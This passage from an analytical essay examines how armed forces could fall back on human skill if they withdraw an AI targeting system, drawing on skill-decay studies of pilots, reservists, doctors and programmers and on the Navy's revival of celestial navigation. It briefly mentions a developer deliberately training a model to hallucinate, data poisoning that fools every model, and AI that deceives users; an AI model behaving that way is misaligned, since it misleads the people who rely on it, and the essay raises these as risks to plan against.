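A military may not have several replacement machines to choose from. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, the Pentagon's Replicator program promised thousands of autonomous systems by mid-2025 but delivered hundreds. When NNSA was refurbishing the B61 bomb, tests suggested that it could not reuse an old plastic, so it spent $11 million developing a replacement that it never managed to produce. GAO found that the original plastic became acceptable again because the military dropped a requirement dating from the 1960s. Commanders with an untrustworthy machine and no substitute might likewise ask whether they still need everything it does.

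### Faults that a replacement may share

Having several suppliers protects a military well if one company withdraws its product or one model is trained to refuse, but much less if the whole technology shares a weakness. The vulnerabilities that CNAS describes, such as hacking and deception of users, apply to general-purpose AI as a class. An enemy can also attack the data, and a false image that reaches every model could fool them all. Petraeus and Flanagan note that China's military has published doctrine on defeating AI systems through corrupted data, among other methods.

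In the earlier example, a replacement machine was worth installing if it removed more than 20 units of harm. Suppose the old system does 40 units of harm and that harm is proportional to the number of faults. Replacing it is worthwhile if the new system shares a quarter of its faults, since that removes 30 units of harm, but not if the new system shares three-quarters, since that removes only 10. A commander choosing a backup therefore needs to know how often the two systems make the same mistakes, as well as how accurate each one is.

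Replacing one company's software with another's also doesn't slow the staff's loss of manual skills, so Vm keeps falling. If the force later discovers a flaw in every available model, it will have less manual skill to fall back on than it had before the first replacement.

Someone must also judge whether the replacement is better. Michael worries that a rogue developer could train a model to hallucinate on purpose. To catch that, the Pentagon would need test cases with reliable answers and, for many military tasks, experienced people to write them. Even the weapons designers who trusted their programs during the testing pause, who were among the best-qualified people in the world, learned they were wrong only after a nuclear explosion.

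Advocates of substitution can answer that even a flawed machine may do better than a careful staff that cannot keep up with the enemy. That could well be true of missile defense, but it is less obvious for choosing which buildings to bomb, where a mistake may kill a family and waiting a few hours may do little harm.

### Four points of dispute

Much of the disagreement between the pessimistic, rebuilding and substitution views comes down to four questions.

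1. **Does the skill return within the time available?** Advocates of rebuilding can count Fogbank as a success even though it took eight years. For the pessimists, a skill that comes back after the war has been lost might as well not come back.

2. **Do teachers and tools survive?** The rebuilding view needs some of both. Iraq bought advanced equipment for its nuclear program, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that a shortage of skilled people still held it back. Advocates of substitution care less about manual teachers, though they need people who can test the next machine.

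3. **Can people do the task at all?** The rebuilding view assumes that they can, at least with more staff or a smaller target list. Advocates of substitution expect more and more of the fighting to be too fast for anyone.

4. **Will leaders revoke a useful system during a war?** A good fallback matters little if nobody is willing to use it. The pessimists expect commanders to keep any system that is helping them win. Advocates of substitution think that a ready replacement makes the decision easier, but Ma reports that the US military was still using Claude against Iran in March 2026, after the president had ordered the Pentagon to phase it out within six months.

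## How quickly manual skills fade and return

Whether a skill comes back in time depends on how far it has faded and how fast people relearn it. Psychologists have measured fading in hundreds of studies and relearning in far fewer. Most of these studies concern people who once had the skill. Research on people who learned a task with AI already doing part of it is only a few years old and covers students, programmers and other civilians.

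### How fast unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), covers skills that involve some physical movement. It draws 1,344 results from 457 reports, each comparing people's performance at the end of training with their performance after a period of disuse. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations with each month of disuse, and speed by 0.06. Over a year, the loss in accuracy comes to about one standard deviation (12 × 0.08 = 0.96). The average trainee would then perform worse than five out of six people did when freshly trained.

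People lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, but took 13 months to lose half their gains in speed. A staff returning to manual work might therefore keep much of its old pace while making many more mistakes, and a commander who judged it by pace would overrate it.

These averages cover very different tasks. A second meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found more decay in mentally demanding tasks and in tasks with a definite beginning and end, such as completing a checklist. Skills can also fade at different rates within a single job. Goodwin and Dyer, of the US Army Research Institute, studied soldiers' digital skills and found virtually no decay in sending free-text messages or using a line-of-sight tool. They recommend aiming refresher training at the most perishable skills, which a unit must first identify.

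### Steering lasts longer than keeping track

Pilots are the clearest example of this unevenness. In a classic 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. According to the summary in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls if they had learned these skills well. But they had become significantly worse at remembering the steps of a procedure, working out where the aircraft was, doing mental arithmetic and recognizing that something was abnormal.

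Casner told Inside Science that people learn hand-eye skills, such as tying shoes, by repeating them until they no longer have to think, and that these skills tend to last. Cognitive skills require a person to stop and consider the situation. Feedback probably matters too. A pilot who drifts off course can see the needle move and correct the drift, but completing the first six steps of a procedure doesn't remind the pilot of a forgotten seventh.

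Building a target list by hand depends almost entirely on the kind of skill that fades faster. The analyst has to remember which checks a target has passed, notice when two sources disagree and estimate how far a blast will reach. If targeting staff lose skills the way pilots do, they would lose them faster than a gun crew would.

### Five days of retraining

A badly faded skill could still return quickly. Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994), in *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, noted that there was little evidence on whether the skills that decay most also take longest to relearn. The Individual Ready Reserve consists mainly of soldiers who have finished active duty but still owe the Army time. The Army called up 20,000 of them for the 1991 Gulf War, and the same research group tested a sample. Those soldiers had lost the most skill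 early in their time away, and their Army aptitude test scores helped predict how much they lost.

Two years later, the group measured relearning. The Army brought volunteers from the reserve to Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, for a mobilization exercise, and the researchers analyzed the results of 76 combat engineers. All had been off active duty for at least seven months, and some for around ten years. Half had served at least one full tour, while the rest had spent only three to nine months on active duty, for initial training. Instructors retrained them for five days, from before dawn until ten at night, and spent the last three days on engineering tasks such as laying mines and priming explosives.

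The soldiers' average score on written questions about the tasks in the retraining course rose from 62 to 74 percent, and the share who reached the 70 percent standard rose from 38 to 63 percent. The average score on questions about material the course left out stayed at 48 percent, so the soldiers had not simply become better at taking the test. Before retraining, instructors invited soldiers to try each task in practice, and the few who accepted mostly failed. After retraining, soldiers completed more than 80 percent of their practical tests with no errors and no prompting.

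The length of time a soldier had been away had no systematic effect on the first written score or on the improvement. This seems to conflict with a steady monthly decline. But if people lose most of a skill in the first few months, everyone in the exercise had already been away long enough to lose most of it. The groups were also small, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

Aptitude and earlier service mattered more. Of the soldiers with above-median aptitude scores, 93 percent reached the written standard after retraining, compared with fewer than half of the rest. Soldiers who had served a full tour started at a higher level, but those among them with below-median aptitude scores made no measurable gain on the written test in the five days of retraining.

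Relearning is usually faster than learning the first time. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began the systematic study of forgetting in 1885, measured how much he still remembered by how much time he saved when relearning it. Wisher and colleagues suggest that people keep the general knowledge behind a skill for years and rebuild the skill around it. Practicing well beyond the first success also slows decay, which may be why a full tour helped.

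The exercise gives some idea of the time saved. Soldiers with above-median aptitude scores and no training beyond their initial course arrived knowing much less than newly qualified engineers. Five days later, they matched engineers finishing a first tour of two to three years. But there were only 12 of these soldiers, and the comparison covers only the tasks in the shortened course, which left out many tasks in the Army's full refresher program.

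A commander should be cautious about the high practical pass rate, because soldiers took each test straight after the lesson and instructors prompted those who got stuck. Wisher and colleagues doubted that soldiers who needed a lot of prompting could do the task later without help. Drill sergeants also taught 12 basic soldiering tasks, such as putting on a protective mask, and passed every soldier on all of them, yet scores on the written questions about those tasks barely changed. The researchers warned against applying their findings beyond step-by-step procedures. Choosing targets involves such procedures, but it also takes judgment, which the tests at Fort Leonard Wood did not cover.

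### Pilots who still fly, but with automation

The engineers had stopped doing their old job altogether. People who work with automation usually stay in the job and watch the machine, which might preserve some of their skills. Researchers can test this by measuring return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do when the automation they have been using is taken away.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a navigation computer. Only two ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls) switched off. The pilots still flew well by hand. During the approach to the airport, for example, the researchers found no significant difference between flying with the automation and without it.

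The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the computer. All 16 had considerable training in this method, but none had practiced it recently.

| Step in navigating without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune in the beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
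| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 |

Almost all the pilots managed the first two steps, so they still knew how to work the equipment. The errors came later, when pilots stopped consulting the chart and lost track of the next step. Four read out an instruction to descend and then did not descend. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

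Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilots remarked that something was wrong, but they had more trouble working out what it was. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

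Some pilots had kept their skills better than others. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and differences in mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in performance. Following the computer's work closely may preserve the skill, or pilots who concentrate may simply be better pilots, and a sample of 16 is too small to tell which.

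Other researchers have found a greater loss of hand-flying skill, which is closer to what Bainbridge expected. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a large European airline. The captains had far more flying hours (about 15,000 against 3,400) but had made only 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. In the simulator, the autopilot failed on the way into Munich and the pilots had to land by hand. Seven captains (26 percent) strayed outside the limits that pilots must meet to keep their licenses, compared with two first officers (7 percent).

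The captains were also about 20 years older and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy, so practice might not explain the whole gap. Haslbeck and Hoermann's larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), partly addressed this problem by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of performance, with long-haul pilots doing worse. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total flying experience or years since flight school.

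The disagreement with Casner and colleagues is probably smaller than it looks. They counted a pilot as off course only when the needle had moved all the way across its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues set the limit at one dot, a much smaller deviation. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, and pilots confident in their flying may be more likely to volunteer. Hand-flying skills do seem to fade, but less seriously than navigation and diagnosis skills.

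A commander cannot find out how much skill people have lost by asking them. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on every maneuver was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

All of these pilots had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, so the studies mainly measure skill decay. But the researchers tested them only after years of automated flying, and an earlier test would have shown more directly how much skill each pilot had lost. The studies also stop at the first bad performance, so they don't show how quickly skill returns. A pilot who misses a heading may fly perfectly two days later, and that later performance matters more to a force deciding whether to withdraw a system.

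### Doctors before and after AI

Colonoscopy resembles targeting more than flying does, because the doctor searches moving images for small growths that are easy to miss. AI systems now mark possible growths on the screen, much as Maven highlights possible targets. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors' unaided performance changed after four centers in Poland began using such a system in late 2021.

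According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from before the doctors began using AI with 648 from after. The same 19 doctors did all of them without AI. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. If the patients were similar, the doctors were missing about six more people with adenomas in every hundred they examined.

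HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so the true effect could be small or very large. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and something else may have changed at the centers over those months, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients.

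The drop was surprisingly fast. All of the records come from September 2021 to March 2022, so the doctors had used AI for only a few months. Each of them had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they kept doing them throughout, so ordinary forgetting seems an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on the website of The Hospitalist, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior." The doctors may have begun to search less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out.

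The difference matters for revocation because a doctor who has lost the ability to recognize a flat, pale growth needs retraining, while one who has become less watchful may need only a few days of knowing that no software will help. The researchers could not tell which had happened, because the centers kept their AI and there was no chance to see whether the detection rate recovered. The study therefore measures how well experts perform when they return to manual work, but not how much of the decline came from lost skill.

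### People who never learned the skill

For recruits, the important factor is how much they learn while a machine is helping them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

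The AI group scored 17 percent lower on a quiz that tested whether people could find mistakes in code, read it and understand the ideas behind it, which are the skills they would need to check an AI's work. The AI group was also not significantly faster on average, since some people spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to running into errors and fixing them alone.

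How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more than whether they had one. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Programmers who asked for explanations, or who had the AI write code and then made sure they understood it, averaged between 65 and 86 percent on the quiz. Those who left the writing or the debugging to the AI averaged between 24 and 39 percent. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the curious ones might have learned more under any conditions. The quiz also came immediately after the task, as InfoQ (2026) notes, so it doesn't measure what either group would remember a month later.

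Larger experiments have found both losses and gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews them and distinguishes people using a skill they already have from people still learning one. In one trial with about 1,000 high-school students, a standard chatbot raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and did not detectably lower exam scores. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

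The newest of these experiments, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), used logic puzzles in three phases. Making AI help cheaper led people to ask for it more often, and those who asked did worse after the help ended. Their performance was more closely related to how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked.

A recruit who joins a targeting cell after Maven is in much the same position as the students with the standard chatbot. The software gives answers and the work gets done, but the recruit may learn little about how to do it. If the software made analysts mark an image themselves before showing its own marks, they might learn something, but the work would be slower. Fan warns that none of these studies is large or general enough to establish whether AI is eroding skill across a population. An army is also a rather unusual population,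 and recruits would use the software for years, while most of the studies' participants used AI for minutes or weeks.

### What this means for retraining a unit

On this evidence, the rebuilding view is strongest for people who once did the job well. Many of them could probably return to useful work within weeks, even after years away. Newcomers would probably need much longer. The Army's mobilization plans at the time of the Fort Leonard Wood exercise allowed about two weeks to retrain recently trained reservists and four weeks for a fuller refresher course, but teaching soldiers a new specialty could take several months.

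Suppose a targeting cell of 20 has 8 people who built target lists before Maven and 12 who did not, and that those planning times apply to targeting. If the commander withdrew the software on the first day of a 38-day campaign, the 8 veterans could be back in practice by the end of the second week, but the other 12 would still be in training when the campaign ended. Two of the veterans would probably have to teach them, leaving 6 people to do the work of 20. Ten years later, when the veterans have retired, the cell would have no one who could be ready in time or train the others.

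A unit that had to retrain quickly would do well to start with its most experienced people, regardless of how recently they did the work. It should spend most of its time on tracking a long process and diagnosing errors, since those skills fade most and matter most when the data are bad. It would also need to test people some days after their lessons, without an instructor to prompt them. Otherwise it could send people back to work who had already forgotten what they learned.

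None of these studies took AI away from trained military staff and measured how long their manual skills took to return. In Just Security's *AI’s Hidden National Security Cost*, a former Pentagon official argues that AI threatens national security skills, but relies on civilian research about office workers, people writing with AI help and the Polish doctors. In March 2026, Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affects its users.

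An experiment could fill much of this gap without waiting for a war. Researchers would first have several targeting cells build lists by hand from the same set of old satellite images, and record their speed and accuracy. Half of the cells would then work with AI for six months or a year, while the others kept up regular manual practice. The researchers would then take the software away from everyone. The first day's results would show how far performance had dropped, but testing would continue until each cell had returned to its original standard or clearly would not. The researchers would also need to test cells of recruits who had only ever worked with AI, and compare them with the standard the veterans had set.

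Researchers at HumRRO, who helped the US Army improve its basic training in the 1970s, had already asked for part of this. They had tested soldiers only six weeks after training, and they wanted studies with longer gaps that also measured how much effort it took to restore what the soldiers had lost. No one has yet measured that effort for targeting staff who use AI, and whether the 38 days are enough depends on it.

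## GPS dependence and the Navy's return to celestial navigation

Targeting with AI is too new for anyone to have reversed it on a large scale, but automated navigation has a longer record. The US Naval Academy taught officers to find their position from the stars for more than a century. The Navy stopped teaching the skill once the Global Positioning System (GPS) did the job better, but later resumed the training. It kept using GPS throughout and restored celestial navigation as a manual fallback, so the case can show whether a force can recover a dropped skill, but not whether commanders would give up a machine they rely on.

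### From a star to a position

At any moment, every star is directly above one point on the Earth, called its ground position. A navigator there would see the star straight overhead, at an altitude of 90 degrees above the horizon. The farther the navigator is from that point, the lower the star appears. Kruse's *Celestial Navigation* gives the example of Vega at an altitude of 42 degrees 30.1 minutes (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). Subtracting this from 90 degrees leaves 47 degrees 29.9 minutes. One minute of arc on the Earth's surface is one nautical mile, so the ship is 47 × 60 + 29.9 = 2,849.9 nautical miles from Vega's ground position.

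The ship must therefore be somewhere on a circle with that radius. A second star gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points. These are usually so far apart that the navigator knows at once which one is the ship's position.

The navigator measures a star's altitude with a sextant, a hand-held instrument whose mirrors make the star appear to touch the horizon. An almanac gives the star's ground position, the point on Earth directly beneath it, for each moment of the year. The Earth turns one minute of arc every four seconds, so a four-second clock error shifts the calculated position of a ship at the equator by one nautical mile. The navigator then corrects the reading, does the trigonometry (usually with printed tables) and draws the result on a chart. Midshipmen in the 1990s sometimes entered 20 figures for a single star.

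A GPS receiver does something similar, but far more precisely, by timing radio signals from satellites. In AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, the Academy instructor Ryan Rogers estimates that a skilled navigator can get within 1.5 miles of the true position, compared with a few feet for GPS. But another instructor, Alex Reardon, says in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* that even a skilled navigator may be off by several miles.

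GPS also works at any hour and in any weather. To sight a star with an ordinary sextant, a navigator must see the star and the horizon at the same time, which generally means dusk or dawn under a clear sky. The navigator can take some sights of the sun during the day. Between sights, the crew estimates the ship's position from its speed, its heading and the time since the last fix, a method called dead reckoning.

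### Why the Navy stopped, and why it started again

The Navy gave up celestial navigation in stages and restored it in stages.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Naval Academy cuts its required course but keeps some lessons |
| 2000 | ROTC, which trains officers at civilian universities, stops teaching the subject |
| 2006 | The Academy drops it completely, and the Navy ends training in the fleet |
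| 2011 | The Navy restores lessons for the navigators and assistant navigators of surface ships |
| 2015 | The Academy restores three hours of lessons, and three ROTC units begin trial courses |
| 2016 | Planned start of renewed training for enlisted sailors |

Accounts differ on when the Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. AP dates the cut to 1998, while *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's announcement, gives 2006. AP mentions that some teaching continued for a few years, so the dates could both be right if the full course ended in 1998 and the remaining lessons ended in 2006.

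Training for enlisted sailors, mainly quartermasters (navigation specialists), seems to have returned more slowly than planned. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) dates the return of basic lessons for quartermasters and junior officers to 2017. In February 2019, a quartermaster on the aircraft carrier John C. Stennis still described the subject as becoming part of their school's curriculum again (Ripley, 2019, *Navigating by the Stars*).

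The original cut to the celestial navigation course began with a 1996 review of the Academy's whole curriculum, partly prompted by a cheating scandal. The reviewers considered the course outdated. The superintendent consulted the commanders of Navy ships, then dropped it and added lessons on computer navigation. Many retired navigators objected, but the midshipmen were relieved.

Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed the Navy's training when celestial navigation returned, explained in NPR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* why it had been dropped. Young officers had to learn the Voyage Management System, which combines GPS, radar and other sensors to track the ship on an electronic chart. The system was complex, and White said "we don't have infinite training time available." This is close to what the pessimistic view of dependence predicts. The Academy had a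 fixed number of classroom hours and a new system to teach, and it dropped celestial navigation without anyone there deciding that the Navy should be unable to sail without GPS.

White also said that electronic navigation had since become easier to use and needed less training. The shortage of training time that helped push out celestial navigation was therefore partly temporary, though the gap it left lasted about a decade. An army that drops manual targeting courses to make time for training on difficult new software might similarly find, ten years later, that the software has become easy to learn but the instructors who taught manual targeting have left.

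Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then the head of the Navy, ordered the return to celestial navigation. The Navy's reasons for it were not entirely consistent. Rogers said computers had left the Navy with no backup and pointed to the risk of cyberattack. Reardon gave his class the same reason. But a Navy spokeswoman, Kate Meadows, denied that fear of cyberattacks had influenced the Academy's decision. White spoke mostly of making sure officers understood the fundamentals, and compared an officer who did not to a driver who blindly follows a car's navigation system.

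Accidents had already given the Navy reason to worry about basic navigation skills. In 2013 the minesweeper Guardian ran onto a reef in the Philippines. GPS had given the ship's position correctly, but its digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place. A Navy investigation found that the crew had relied entirely on GPS fixes and failed to heed lighthouses. A star sight with an error of 1.5 miles would have been little use so close to a reef, but a bearing on a lighthouse might have saved the ship. The accident therefore supports checking electronic charts against visible landmarks more than it supports teaching sextant use.

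A daily star sight would be more useful for catching an unnoticed loss of GPS. A U.S. Naval Institute article explains that some electronic systems switch to dead reckoning when they lose the signal. Unless someone has set the right alarms, the crew may not notice, because the ship's symbol keeps moving smoothly across the chart while the real ship drifts away from the displayed position. In mid-ocean there is no lighthouse to reveal the error, but a sextant is accurate enough to show that the ship is 20 miles off.

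### Where the teachers came from

The Academy could restart its lessons because much of what it needed had survived. It still had its sextants, which had cost about $1,500 each, because it had kept them when the course ended in 1998, even though museums and yacht owners had asked for them. Yachtsmen continued to buy sextants as a backup, so at least one manufacturer stayed in business. The new lessons used an existing textbook.

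The US Merchant Marine Academy in Kings Point, New York, which trains officers for cargo ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of its instructors, Timothy Tisch, shared materials to help the Naval Academy rebuild its program.

In 2016, four Kings Point midshipmen were on board the destroyer Benfold when it was due to sail from Japan to Guam. The crew had mostly lost the skill of celestial navigation, and the ship's commander, Justin Harts, had become rusty and did not feel able to teach it himself. In *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*, Harts describes asking the students to work with his quartermasters and find Guam without GPS or the ship's inertial navigation system, which tracks position by sensing the ship's movements. They covered 1,341 miles with sextants, books, a watch and a pocket calculator, and were never more than four miles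 off the planned track.

A few older sailors had also kept the skill. Matthew Searer, the senior quartermaster on the Stennis in 2019, had learned it from his first chief aboard the Guardian, the minesweeper whose later crew followed GPS onto the reef. A ship's crew can evidently lose a skill that one of its chiefs used to teach, simply because its members change every few years.

Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, had tried to prepare for such losses long before the Academy cut its course. In the early 1980s he founded the Navigation Foundation, a nonprofit that kept in touch with people who had taught celestial navigation so the country could call on them in an emergency. Carraway thought the United States might have to switch off its own GPS because an enemy could use the signals. That would have been a true revocation, but it has never happened. The foundation had more than 500 navigators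 at its peak but disbanded in 2002. Carraway told AP, "The old celestial navigators all passed away."

By the time the Navy wanted teachers again, the foundation had been gone for nine years. It had mainly kept a list of aging navigators, while Kings Point lasted because it trained new ones every year. Kings Point had its own reason to keep teaching the skill, since its students still had to master it to become officers at sea. A register of retired targeting analysts would run out like the foundation's list. A force worried about losing manual targeting would therefore need an organization that still taught beginners and had its own reason to continue. It isn't obvious who would keep teaching people to build target lists by hand once the armed forces had stopped.

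RNT Foundation's *Maritime Academies Teach GPS-Free Navigation… that Requires GPS* (2016) reports that most ships had long since disposed of their chronometers, the navigators' precise clocks, because GPS gave better time. Students learning to navigate by sextant were therefore still taking the exact time from GPS. Doug Taggart, an engineer, noticed this aboard the Coast Guard's training ship Eagle, and the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, heard that the same thing happened on Navy and merchant ships.

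Suppose a watch used for celestial navigation loses half a second a day. Thirty days after the last GPS signal, it is 15 seconds slow, which causes an error of 3.75 nautical miles in a ship's calculated position at the equator. A navigator who had recorded the watch's daily loss beforehand could easily correct for nearly all of this. But a crew that had never practiced without GPS might not realize it needed a watch until the signal was gone.

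### Three hours at the Academy

The Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, and the change attracted much more attention than its size deserved. The instruction took up three hours of a broader navigation course and covered theory through slides, homework and tests. An Academy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that midshipmen learned the concepts but not how to use a sextant. One student, Peter Hogan, thought learning to use one properly could fill a year of classes.

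Outside the classroom, nearly 600 midshipmen went on summer cruises in small vessels and, by the Navy's account, learned in practice what a day's navigation involves. The offshore sailing team used celestial navigation in a race to Bermuda.

A few hours of theory may be reasonable for an officer who will never be a ship's navigator, but the Navy gave much more training to those who would navigate. By early 2016, its Surface Warfare School in Newport, Rhode Island, was teaching commissioned officers celestial navigation for 26 hours, including sextant practice, which was almost nine times as long as the Academy's lessons.

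The Navy has since expanded the training. According to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*, the Newport course for future navigators and their assistants grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven. Students take noon sights of the sun, learn the constellations in a planetarium and plot positions on paper charts before they use the electronic system. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the course, says this order teaches them to recognize when the screen looks wrong. The pass rate for enlisted sailors from the fleet has risen by 17 percent with the longer course. Newly enlisted quartermasters also learn celestial navigation at a school in Great Lakes, Illinois. Glunt (2026) filmed a class there in April for *Surface Warfare Engineering School Command (SWESC) Great Lakes Trains Navy Quartermasters*.

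Practice at sea has been harder to restore than lessons on land. Since 2015, the Navy's navigation manual has required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation daily. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the navigator course whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that they dropped celestial navigation first when administrative work piled up. The poll was informal, and some students had probably never held a navigation job. But people rarely exaggerate their neglect of a subject to the person teaching it, so the true figure may be lower.

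The commander of the Navy's surface forces has more recently ordered ships to practice on every open-ocean crossing. That may work better than the daily rule, because crossings are less frequent and offer long stretches of open water. But the daily rule shows that an order is not enough. O'Donnell and Chlaupek want navigators to hand in the previous day's completed checklist with the noon report to the captain, which would at least show the captain when a day was missed.

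### From Hawaii to California without electronics

The most demanding published test of the revived skill took place in February 2022, when the amphibious assault ship Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego with its bridge crew cut off from GPS, electronic charts and every other electrical navigation aid. Caroline Stanton Chlaupek was the ship's navigator, and O'Donnell came aboard to help. They calculated positions from star sights by hand instead of using STELLA, the Navy's program for doing so.

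The ship strayed five nautical miles off its track on the first day but stayed within two after that. By the time it reached San Diego, the crew was consistently plotting positions to within one nautical mile, which is accurate enough for a ship in the middle of the Pacific.

Accuracy was less of a problem than the long waits between fixes and the workload. The crew routinely went 12 hours overnight without a fix, and twice went more than 15 because of cloud. A ship steering one degree off course at 16 knots will be over three nautical miles to one side after 12 hours, so every correction had to be small and carefully considered. Chlaupek and O'Donnell each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the hand calculations alone took three or four hours a day. Two experts could keep this up for a five-day crossing but probably not through a war, so the Navy would need more navigators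 or would have to relieve them of their other duties.

The Essex was also unusually well prepared. Chlaupek had been training the crew since she joined the ship the previous April. On two earlier ocean crossings, they had kept paper plots and checked them against GPS. During the test, sailors in another compartment watched the ship's true position and had orders to step in if the ship went ten miles off track. Even so, Chlaupek says in the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* that most captains would have rejected the idea as too risky. The destroyer Porter made a similar crossing of the Atlantic in June 2023, after its navigator and senior quartermaster asked to try.

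A crew that lost GPS without warning would have none of this preparation, but it would probably do better than the comparison suggests because it could still use STELLA. The program needs a computer and a sextant reading but no satellite. A sailor takes the sight, and the software does the mathematics. O'Donnell and Chlaupek believe that any graduate of the navigator course or the quartermaster school can navigate with it, so the skill most of the fleet could fall back on is already partly automated. The U.S. Coast Guard Academy also teaches its cadets celestial navigation through STELLA, according to its *Getting Hands-On*.

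That division of labor seems sensible, because the program removes the slowest and most error-prone part of the work, and a small computer is much harder for an enemy to disrupt than a satellite signal. But a ship that loses electrical power also loses the program, unless it has a charged laptop. Reardon was once on a ship that lost all power when its generators flooded, and he recalled that being uncomfortable with celestial navigation had made it "a little bit scary."

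The Navy took five years after 2006 to restart lessons for its navigators. Another five years passed before the Benfold's voyage to Guam, and six more before the Essex crossed half the Pacific. Most of that time reflects low priority rather than the difficulty of the skill, since the Benfold's quartermasters were competing with the midshipmen for accuracy by the end of a single voyage. This is fairly good evidence that lost skills can be rebuilt, but the Navy had favorable conditions, including a neighboring academy with teachers to spare and no enemy forcing a deadline.

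### What a sextant cannot restore

GPS denial is the loss of usable satellite navigation signals through jamming, spoofing or damage. Jamming drowns out the signals with radio noise, while spoofing uses false signals to make a receiver report the wrong position. A crew with a sextant can still find its ship's position while crossing an ocean despite jamming or spoofing, but armed forces also use GPS for other tasks.

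The Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* lists several other military uses of GPS, including aiming artillery, steering drones and keeping communications on time. A radio that jumps between frequencies to avoid jamming, for example, works only if both ends jump at the same moment. Brian Weeden, a former Air Force officer, told NPR that the US military uses GPS to synchronize all of its operations. A sextant can't provide this timing, because its user must already know the exact time.

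A navigator cannot take over when a guided weapon loses GPS. Russian forces have disrupted GPS across Ukraine since 2022. In 2024 assessments, Ukrainian intelligence blamed this disruption for the worse performance of two American weapons, the Excalibur artillery shell and a kit that turns ordinary bombs into long-range gliding ones. An artillery crew can return to aiming unguided shells by map and calculation, as earlier crews did. But it will need many more shells to hit the same target, so this fallback depends on ammunition stocks as much as on the crew's skill.

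The revocation threshold can therefore be low for one use of GPS and very high for another. As an illustration, if Va is 100 in both cases, Vm might be 95 for crossing the Pacific, where a two-mile error rarely matters, and 5 for hitting a particular bridge with a single shell. This difference suggests that a planner would have to ask whether the military could do without GPS for each task, rather than as a whole.

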